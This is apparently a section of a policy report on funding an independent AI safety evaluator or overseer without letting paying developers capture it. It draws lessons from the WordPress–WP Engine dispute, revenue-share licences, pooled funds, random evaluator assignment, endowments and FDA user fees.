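WordPress is free software for building websites, and more than 40% of websites use it. Matt Mullenweg co-created it in 2003 and later founded Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting. Automattic says it gave the WordPress trademark to a nonprofit, the WordPress Foundation, in 2010. The foundation licensed the commercial rights back to Automattic, exclusively and free of charge. Mullenweg runs Automattic, sits on the foundation's board and controls WordPress.org, the site that supplies updates to most WordPress users.

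In September 2024 Automattic demanded that WP Engine, a rival hosting company, pay 8% of its revenue for a trademark licence, either in cash or by assigning staff to work on WordPress. WP Engine's revenue was roughly $400 million a year, so it would have owed about $32 million a year, nearly four times what METR spent in 2024.

Mullenweg had a reasonable complaint. WP Engine had built a large business on software that other people mostly wrote, and he said it contributed about 40 hours of work a week to the project, compared with nearly 4,000 from Automattic. But if WP Engine had chosen to pay in cash, 8% of what its customers paid would have gone to Automattic, which was trying to win those customers away.

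WP Engine refused and sued. According to PPC Land's *WordPress founders beat major lawsuit claims in federal court ruling*, it alleges that Mullenweg threatened a "scorched earth nuclear approach" unless it agreed to pay. Mullenweg then blocked WP Engine from WordPress.org, which stopped its customers from updating their sites' add-ons in the usual way. In December 2024 a federal judge in California ordered Automattic to end the block. The technology blogger Werdmuller thought the order was almost inevitable, but noted Automattic's objection that the judge had ruled before seeing the full evidence.

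In the court's next big ruling, in September 2025, the judge threw out WP Engine's claim of attempted extortion because the company couldn't show that California law allows a private lawsuit for it. Courthouse News reports that she also partly dismissed the antitrust claims but let WP Engine rewrite them. Search Engine Journal's *WP Engine Vs. Automattic* reports that nine other claims went ahead, including one for intentional interference with contracts.

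Automattic countersued WP Engine for trademark infringement in October 2025. Automattic's *Defending Open Source* (2025) accepts that WP Engine at first used the WordPress name mostly to refer to the software, which trademark law allows. It argues that after a private equity firm took control of WP Engine, the company began exploiting the name and reputation of WordPress and broke commitments to the community. WP Engine replies that its use of the name is fair and follows longstanding industry practice, according to PPC Land's *Automattic files counterclaims in WP Engine trademark dispute*.

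Two of WP Engine's later claims matter for anyone designing a licence. The company says Automattic's internal documents name at least ten other hosting companies that "could be approached" for similar fees (webhosting.today, *WP Engine claims Automattic planned royalty fees*, 2026). It also says Automattic never transferred the WordPress trademark to the nonprofit (HostingAdvice, *WP Engine Says Automattic Never Transferred the WordPress Trademark to Its Nonprofit*).

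Both sides were still gathering evidence in April 2026. Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al* reports that a magistrate judge found it plausible, but did not conclude, that Mullenweg had deleted relevant messages, or let others delete them, when he had a duty to keep them.

Whether Automattic or WP Engine wins, the nonprofit foundation gave rival companies little protection. If Automattic is right, the foundation holds the trademark but gave a company with competitors the power to charge for it, and if WP Engine is right, the foundation never had that power.

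### Licences that take a share of revenue

Some programmers would rather put the fee in the software licence. Bruce Perens, who wrote most of the original definition of open source, released a first draft of a "Post-Open" licence in March 2024, according to FOSS Force's *Is Bruce Perens' Post Open License Necessary?*. Under it, large companies would pay, and individuals and nonprofits would use the software for free.

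The *Post-Open Paid Contract* (2024) charges a company 1% of its entire revenue if it earns more than $5 million a year and wants to modify the software, build it into devices it sells or offer it as an online service. One payment covers every program in the collection. Each company reports roughly how much it used each program, and these reports determine how the money is divided among the developers. An outside accounting firm receives the reports and passes on only the totals.

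The distribution rule is clever because a company owes the same 1% however much it uses, so it saves nothing by hiding its usage. An AI institution should be careful about copying it, though. If licensees' usage decided which safety tests got funding, the money might go to the tests that were easiest to pass.

The fee looks far too high for large companies. IBM takes in more than $60 billion a year, so it would owe over $600 million, and Perens accepts that IBM may never join. The contract also applies to customers. If a supermarket chain with $1 billion in revenue rented an online booking system that ran on Post-Open software, it would have to sign too and pay $10 million a year.

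DeepGov's *Open Source Funding License*, another draft, charges 1% only on revenue from products that contain the software. If the booking system were the chain's own product and earned $10 million a year, the chain would owe $100,000. A company can also pay nothing and follow the AGPL, the licence that makes online services publish their source code. Its other terms are:

- Companies pay quarterly, once the products earn more than $1,000 in a quarter.
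- An outside auditor checks the figures each year if this revenue exceeds $1 million.
- A neutral formula, which nobody should be able to manipulate easily, divides the money among all the programs in the product that use the same licence.
- A company that stops paying must either stop using the software or switch to the AGPL within 90 days.

The accepted definition of open source, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, rules out royalties on redistribution and discrimination against any group or field of work, including business. Post-Open breaks both rules. DeepGov's paid option doesn't meet the definition either, but software under its licence could still count as open source because the AGPL does. A licence that banned unsafe uses, like the self-propagating one that Vendrov and Kozak proposed, would also fail to meet the definition.

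The open-source label makes software available to users that a new licence would start without. Many companies let their engineers use anything with an approved open-source licence without consulting a lawyer, and Debian, a popular version of Linux, keeps software that fails a similar test out of its main collection.

No significant project appears to have adopted either draft, and both carry warnings not to use them yet. Perens (2024) says that no qualified lawyer has finished the text, and that he hasn't worked out how to structure the administering body "so that people can trust it". An AI institution would have to solve the same problem before asking anyone for money.

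Revenue shares can work for software that isn't open source. Epic Games charges most studios that build a game with its Unreal Engine 5% of what the game earns after the first $1 million. A studio can't easily replace the engine halfway through making a game. Unity, a rival, tried to exploit the same difficulty in 2023, when it announced a fee per installation that would also have applied to games already on sale. Studios threatened to leave, and Unity cancelled the fee a year later.

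### Who controls the name, the fee and the exit

| Project | Who holds the name | Who decides what companies pay | What a company can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Linus Torvalds | The Linux Foundation's board, mostly from member companies | Stop paying and keep using Linux |
| Firefox | Mozilla | Mozilla and Google, by negotiation | Google can stop paying and risk losing the default |
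| WordPress | The WordPress Foundation, though WP Engine disputes this | Automattic | Keep the code, but risk losing the name and access to WordPress.org |
| Post-Open | Not settled | The contract, at 1% of revenue | Avoid the software |

Open-source users who dislike how an owner behaves can copy the code and continue developing it under another name, which is called forking. Several large financial institutions did this in 2025 to create Fluxnova, a program for managing business processes, according to the Linux Foundation's report. Forking protects users from an owner that raises its price, but it would also let a developer escape the safety duties an institution imposes.

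A developer could rebuild the monitoring tool for $40 million. If the institution published the tool as open source, the developer could instead fork it and perhaps maintain its own copy for $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years. A licence that required $25 million of safety duties would then cost the developer more than forking, even with no fee. The institution should therefore expect little income from any code it publishes, and should charge for things a developer can't get by forking the code, such as its certification mark, its secret test questions and new entries in its incident database.

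The institution should hold its safety mark itself and never give one company the exclusive right to charge others for it. It also shouldn't sell products that compete with its licensees', or every fee increase will look like an attack on a rival. WP Engine had been in business for 14 years when Automattic made its demand, and by then it couldn't easily stop using the WordPress name. A developer that had advertised a safety mark for ten years would have the same difficulty. A published price list with a limit on annual increases would protect the developer and probably make it more willing to sign.

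The WordPress case also shows the danger of enforcing a licence by cutting off a service. If the institution did this over a disputed fee, a court might order it to restore the service, which is another reason to let an independent panel decide on suspensions. Security updates should continue during a suspension, since the company's customers need them and have no part in the dispute.

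## Ways to separate the payer from the overseer

An independent panel can stop an institution from misusing its power over a licensee, but it doesn't reduce the licensee's power over the institution. A developer has that power because it can choose a lenient evaluator, stop paying after a harsh report, or keep evaluators away from its models. The designs below mostly deal with payment. Unless a contract or a law forbids it, a developer can still refuse access and ruin an assessment that somebody else has paid for. Each design also needs consent, often from the companies it would restrain.

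### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie's proposed AI Assessment Fund would collect the 0.05% charge on AI-related capital spending from the leading developers, then choose and pay the evaluators itself. In July 2025, they expected the charge to raise $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compared to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Spending has since grown so much that Amazon would owe $110 million if the charge applied to all the capital spending it plans for 2026.

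An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. It would decide which evaluators qualify, based partly on their own security and their experience of attacking models. It would also approve their methods. An evaluator that worked with only one developer would have to leave that developer after a set period, as auditors of British listed companies do.

Rotation uses up time, because each new team has to learn how the developer works. If this takes three months, teams that change every year spend a quarter of their time learning, while teams that change every three years spend about 8%. But a longer term also gives a team more time to grow friendly with the developer's staff.

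With the fund, developers wouldn't hire their own evaluators, so Google couldn't punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report by hiring someone else. But Google could stop paying into the fund. In the earlier worked budget, losing Amazon would cost the fund 39% of its income, so the fund's managers might treat Amazon leniently even if the evaluators felt no pressure.

Every contributor would have to agree to join. At least one developer might agree, since Anthropic has said it would eventually prefer pooled or government funding. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

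The Frontier Model Forum's members have tried something similar on a small scale. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable donors have put more than $10 million into a fund for safety research, which began in October 2023. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The companies' industry body now manages money that was supposed to support independent work.

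The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the second, which gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. They included Apollo Research, Faculty and SecureBio, all of which had agreed by late 2026 to examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's work. This doesn't show that the grants biased anyone, but a pool can't keep evaluators and developers apart if they can also make deals directly. A larger fund should probably restrict such deals.

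The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow research projects. The AI Safety Fund mostly paid for research, not regular assessments of its contributors' models, so it never tested the hardest part of Koivula and Tlaie's plan. It was also tiny compared with the worked budget, in which one year of fees would be about 28 times the $10 million. Its clearest lesson is that a pool's founding contract should name a second independent administrator in case the first one closes.

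### Random assignment at a fixed price

A pool's managers could still favour lenient evaluators. They would have less opportunity to do so if they assigned evaluators at random, paid them a fixed price and repeated some of their work, a combination that greatly reduced false reports in the Gujarat pollution experiment. For AI, it could work like this:

1. The fund publishes a list of approved evaluators and the kinds of assessment each can do.
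2. When a developer is due for an assessment, the fund draws an evaluator at random from those that are qualified and have no conflict of interest.
3. The fund pays a price that it set in advance, whatever the evaluator finds.
4. After the evaluator has finished, the fund may choose the assessment at random for a second team to repeat.

Suppose six developers each have four assessments a year at $2 million per assessment, for a total of $48 million. Repeating five of the 24 assessments adds $10 million, so the whole programme costs about a fifth of the income in the worked budget.

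An evaluator would gain little by hiding a flaw, since the developer couldn't choose it again in return. It would also risk getting caught. If a second team repeats one assessment in five and finds a hidden flaw half the time, each cover-up has a 10% chance of being exposed. An evaluator that hid flaws in four assessments would have a 34% chance of being caught at least once.

Repeat checks require the developer to keep an exact copy of the model and its settings. Otherwise, the developer could blame any disagreement between the two teams on an update. The second team also needs the same access as the first, which doubles the disruption for the developer's staff.

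The main obstacle to random assignment is the shortage of evaluators. If only three organisations can do a job and one has a conflict of interest, two remain in the lottery, and a developer can easily stay on good terms with both. METR might not take part, because it refuses AI companies' money and a pool would only pass that money on. Random assignment therefore suits short, standard tests of hacking or biology better than a long investigation inside a company.

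Developers would have to let in evaluators they hadn't chosen, which they may find harder to accept than the fee. They would probably want the right to reject one on security grounds. One rejection a year, with published reasons, would do little harm, but a developer with unlimited rejections could keep refusing until the lottery produced the evaluator it wanted.

### Payments that companies can't take back

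Meta has given up control of money for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) reports that Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust and added $150 million in 2022. Trustees select the board's members, and Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling.

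But the Oversight Board mainly reviews individual posts, not how Meta runs its business. A company risks little by making an irrevocable payment to an overseer if it has limited the overseer's power over important decisions. Meta also decides whether to add more money when the trust runs low.

An AI institution could make this last problem less urgent with rolling commitments. Suppose Amazon commits $110 million a year for five years and extends the commitment by a year every January. If Amazon refuses to extend it after a harsh report, the institution can still expect almost five years of payments and has time to find other payers.

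The institution would still have some reason to please Amazon. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, permanently losing Amazon's payments from next year would cost it $1.1 billion in today's money. Losing them from the sixth year would cost about $683 million. The commitment therefore removes just 38% of the long-run incentive. It might help more in practice, because managers worry most about next year's salaries, which would be safe.

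Each company would have to agree to the commitment and might ask for a lower fee in return. If a developer goes bankrupt in 2029, its promise to pay in 2031 may be worthless. Money in a trust is safer, but many young companies couldn't afford to hand over five years of fees at once.

### A limit on each payer's share

An institution could adopt this rule by itself, but only if it had enough payers. A limit of 25% per company requires at least four payers, so the worked budget can't meet it with only Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

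Suppose three smaller developers join and pay $20 million each. Total income rises to $342.5 million, of which Amazon pays 32%. To keep every payer's share to 25% or less, the institution can accept only $60 million each from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which reduces total income to $240 million. It would give up 30% of its income to cut the largest payer's share from 32% to 25%.

A strict limit would also give small payers disproportionate power. If one of the $20 million developers left, the other two would pay $40 million between them. The three large companies could then pay only $40 million each, so total income would fall by $80 million, to $160 million.

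The institution can avoid this by charging everyone the full fee and saving the excess. The limit would then apply only to the money the institution relies on for annual spending, and savings could fill the gap when a small payer left.

Limits reduce the threat from any single company but don't help if all the developers oppose the same safety rule. If they agreed to stop paying, that might be an illegal boycott, but each could still decide independently to leave for the same reason.

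### An endowment

An endowment is a sum that an institution invests to fund its work from the returns. If the institution spends 4% of the endowment each year, a yearly budget of $100 million requires $2.5 billion.

A $2.5 billion endowment would equal about 0.44% of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, and they would pay it only once. The institution could also build the endowment gradually. If it saved Amazon's $110 million a year and earned 5% on its investments, it would reach $2.5 billion in about 16 years. That's a long time in AI, but even a partial endowment would make it less risky for the institution to publish a harsh report.

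Wallsten proposes a smaller endowment of $250 million for an institute with 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. That budget would use 4.8% of the endowment annually, and at a 4% spending rate the institute would need $300 million. He hopes that two or three AI companies and one or two foundations will provide the initial funding. Donors would get no board seats, no veto and no right to take their money back, and trustees would serve staggered terms so that nobody could replace them all at once.

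An endowment is the strongest protection against financial pressure because, once the money has arrived, no company can cut the budget in response to a report. But donors can still have a lasting influence through their choice of the first trustees, as Wallsten admits. The endowment should also exclude AI companies from its investments. An ordinary fund that tracks the stock market would hold a lot of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia shares, so the institution would lose money if its findings hurt those companies.

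Wallsten's institute would study how to govern AI and wouldn't need access to developers' models. An institution that tests models would need that access, and if developers denied it, the institution would have much less to examine, even with $100 million a year. Its budget also wouldn't grow automatically with the industry.

An endowed institution could become lazy because nobody can punish it for bad work. Wallsten warns that institutions drift towards easy questions. He wants regular reviews by outsiders who have no stake in the institution's survival or in being hired again.

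The institution should also own its endowment and have its own board. In 2024, Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity, even though donors had given it millions of pounds. Wallsten attributes the closure mainly to friction with the university. More money wouldn't have helped if the university still controlled the institute.

### The levy on drug companies

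A company can't lawfully refuse to pay a statutory levy, such as FASB's compulsory fee in accounting. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes similar funding for a US regulator that could refuse a developer permission to train a powerful model. The companies it regulates could pay for it through fees, as drug companies do for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

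Taxpayers paid for the FDA to review new drugs until 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act allowed the agency to charge drug companies. In the 2025 financial year, a company paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, and a little over $400,000 a year for an approved product, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion cost of reviewing drugs that year. Fees from all industries provide nearly half of the FDA's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

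An AI levy should copy one feature of the FDA's fee formula, which sets the total to be raised each year. The FDA then calculates fees that should raise that amount, with 80% from approved products and 20% from applications. If the FDA approves more drugs, it mostly spreads the same total over more products. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to pay $200 million between them, divided according to their revenue. If the overseer delayed one company's model, that company would pay a smaller share and its rivals a larger one, but the overseer's income would stay the same.

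The levy's weakness is that it expires every five years. The industry group BIO (2026) notes that the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees after 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews the levy. At the end of September 2025, the FDA's fee reserve was enough for about 11.5 weeks.

The FDA negotiates with the companies it regulates before each renewal of its user fees. The latest talks took more than a year, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). In August 2026 the FDA published a draft letter setting out what it would do in return for the fees, and it must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) says that Congress considers the renewal must-pass legislation because the FDA depends on the money.

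The FDA says in slides from its *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* that these talks cover the review process and exclude policy. But the distinction isn't always clear. The *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) welcomes new meetings where companies can resolve manufacturing problems before they delay an approval, and complains that the FDA initially turns down too many drugs that it later approves. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a critique of the FDA, argues that fee laws have made the agency's relationship with the industry more cooperative.

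Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, defended the FDA's fees in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. He said that paying gets a company a timely review but "does not buy yes". He is right about individual applications, because a company can't threaten to withhold its fee if the FDA rejects its drug. The industry's influence comes from negotiating collectively with the FDA over how the agency will work for the next five years.

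Tobacco companies' fees pay for essentially all of the FDA's tobacco programme, $688 million in 2026, and the law that authorises the fees doesn't expire. An AI levy could follow that model, so that companies wouldn't get a regular chance to renegotiate with their overseer.

Congress would have to pass the levy, and AI developers would probably oppose it more strongly than drug companies oppose FDA fees. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, so it gains when fees pay for faster reviews. An AI developer that needs no approval gains little from paying for an overseer. Developers might accept a levy more readily if the same law required them to get a government licence, because they would then want the licensing office to have enough staff.

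### Deadlines and drug safety

In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of drug applications within a fixed time. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors, the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the fees starting. The Chamber of Commerce puts it at 12 months today, or eight for priority drugs. Patients benefit when they get a good drug a year earlier.

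The deadlines may also have made some approvals less safe. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline with those it approved at other times. According to a summary in *News Briefs*, the drugs approved just before the deadline were four to five times as likely to need a serious safety warning or leave the market later. They included Vioxx, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

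The FDA disputed the finding. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but not enough to be statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's head of drugs, said the agency could always refuse approval if it wasn't ready. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them.

The study wasn't an experiment, so difficult drugs might have taken reviewers right up to the deadline. But drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems, which is hard to explain if slow reviews just indicate risky drugs. The study suggests that companies can affect safety through what they ask for in return for a fee, but it doesn't show that payment itself made reviewers lenient, because the FDA could have had the same deadlines with public money.

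Faster reviews can still be worth the risk. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research in which drugs given priority review were twice as likely as other drugs to need changes to their safety or other labelling after approval, but also offered patients much larger health gains. A chatbot update is rarely as urgent, so the case for accepting extra risk is weaker in AI.

Carpenter and his colleagues recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. An AI overseer could promise developers more evaluators, or a progress report after 30 days, without promising a decision by a set date. If it did accept a deadline, missing it should never count as approval.

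### Government budgets

With direct public funding, the overseer takes no money from the companies. A yearly budget of $100 million would be small for the US government, which gives the FDA more than $3 billion a year on top of the fees the agency collects. But ministers or legislators can cut the money or change what the overseer does with it.

The US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years in its original form. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency, with a budget of $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary associated its earlier work with "censorship". Wallsten says that the government dismantled and repurposed it. This is slightly overstated, since the centre continued to test models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek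 later that year. But it lost its original mission without any AI company withdrawing money.

A levy doesn't fully protect an overseer from politicians either. The government eliminated 3,500 posts at the FDA in 2025, nearly a fifth of its workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). The fees may have protected drug reviewers from the worst of the cuts. The FDA's accounts show that staff time on drug reviews rose by 3% that year, although a yearly figure would only partly reflect cuts made during the year.

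Fees can also make it easier for a government to spend less. Congress gave the FDA's human drugs programme $761 million in 2023 and $685 million in 2026, while fees rose from $1.52 billion to $1.81 billion. The fee law requires a minimum amount of public spending on drug reviews, but the minimum is based on what the FDA spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it was $288 million, compared with actual spending of $399 million. An AI law should set a minimum close to current spending.

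Legislators have to approve a government budget, usually every year. They could better protect the overseer by funding it for several years at a time and limiting ministers' control over it. The regulator ControlAI proposes would have commissioners from both main parties with staggered terms, so a new president couldn't immediately replace them all, as long as the courts upheld those protections.

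Public money is especially useful for work that developers would never commission. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring AI systems through evidence such as conversations that users post online and unexpected connections between computers. They interviewed 14 experts and concluded that steady funding from outside the industry would help more than any other structural change. Developers couldn't stop this monitoring by refusing access, but the monitors would still lack the most revealing records, such as a company's internal logs.

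### Captured boards, free riders and antitrust claims

A pooled fund's board could become as dependent on the companies as any evaluator. It could protect them without suppressing a report, for example by requiring evaluators to have ten years' experience, which would exclude a tough newcomer. Companies should therefore have only a minority of the seats, and the board should publish its reasons for rejecting an evaluator. But these rules won't work if the companies can also choose the other members. Universities, consumer groups and insurers could each appoint some of those members instead.

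Companies that stay outside a voluntary scheme can read its published research without paying, and may gain from greater public trust in AI. Avoiding the fee is unlikely to give them much of an advantage, since 0.05% is only $50 for every $100,000 of capital spending. They would gain more by avoiding safety duties and delays. Developers with something to hide also have the most reason to stay out.

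The fund could give only members its approval and incident data, and spend part of its budget testing non-members' public models through ordinary paid accounts. A levy would solve more of the problem, because domestic companies would have to pay. It could also cover foreign developers that sell in the country, but a government may have no practical way to bill a foreign company that only posts its model weights online.

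Rivals that agree on fees also risk antitrust claims. A pool adds a second risk because it buys evaluations on behalf of most of the industry. A qualified evaluator that was excluded or offered a very low price might argue that the developers had used their combined buying power against it. Koivula and Tlaie's independent administrator would help but wouldn't make the pool immune. The pool could also publish its entry rules, let members hire other evaluators and ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan. A levy is much safer because the companies pay under a law rather than an agreement with one another.

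| Design | Developer picks a lenient evaluator | Payer leaves after a harsh report | Pressure on the whole budget | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Prevents it, unless the board is captured | Protects the evaluator but not the fund | Remains, from contributors | Contributing companies |
| Random assignment | Prevents it, if enough evaluators qualify | Protects the evaluator but not the fund | Remains, from contributors | Developers and evaluators, or a legislature |
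| Payments committed for years | No protection | Delays the loss | Delays it | Each paying company |
| Limit on each payer's share | No protection | Makes the loss smaller | Remains, if payers act alike | The institution, once it has enough payers |
| Endowment | Prevents it, if developers grant access | Prevents the loss | Mostly ends, apart from falling investments | Donors, once |
| Statutory levy | Depends on who assigns the evaluator | Prevents the loss | Remains, from industry lobbying and politicians | A legislature, again at each renewal |
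| Government budget | Prevents it, if the state does the testing | No company payments to lose | Remains, from politicians | A legislature, usually every year |
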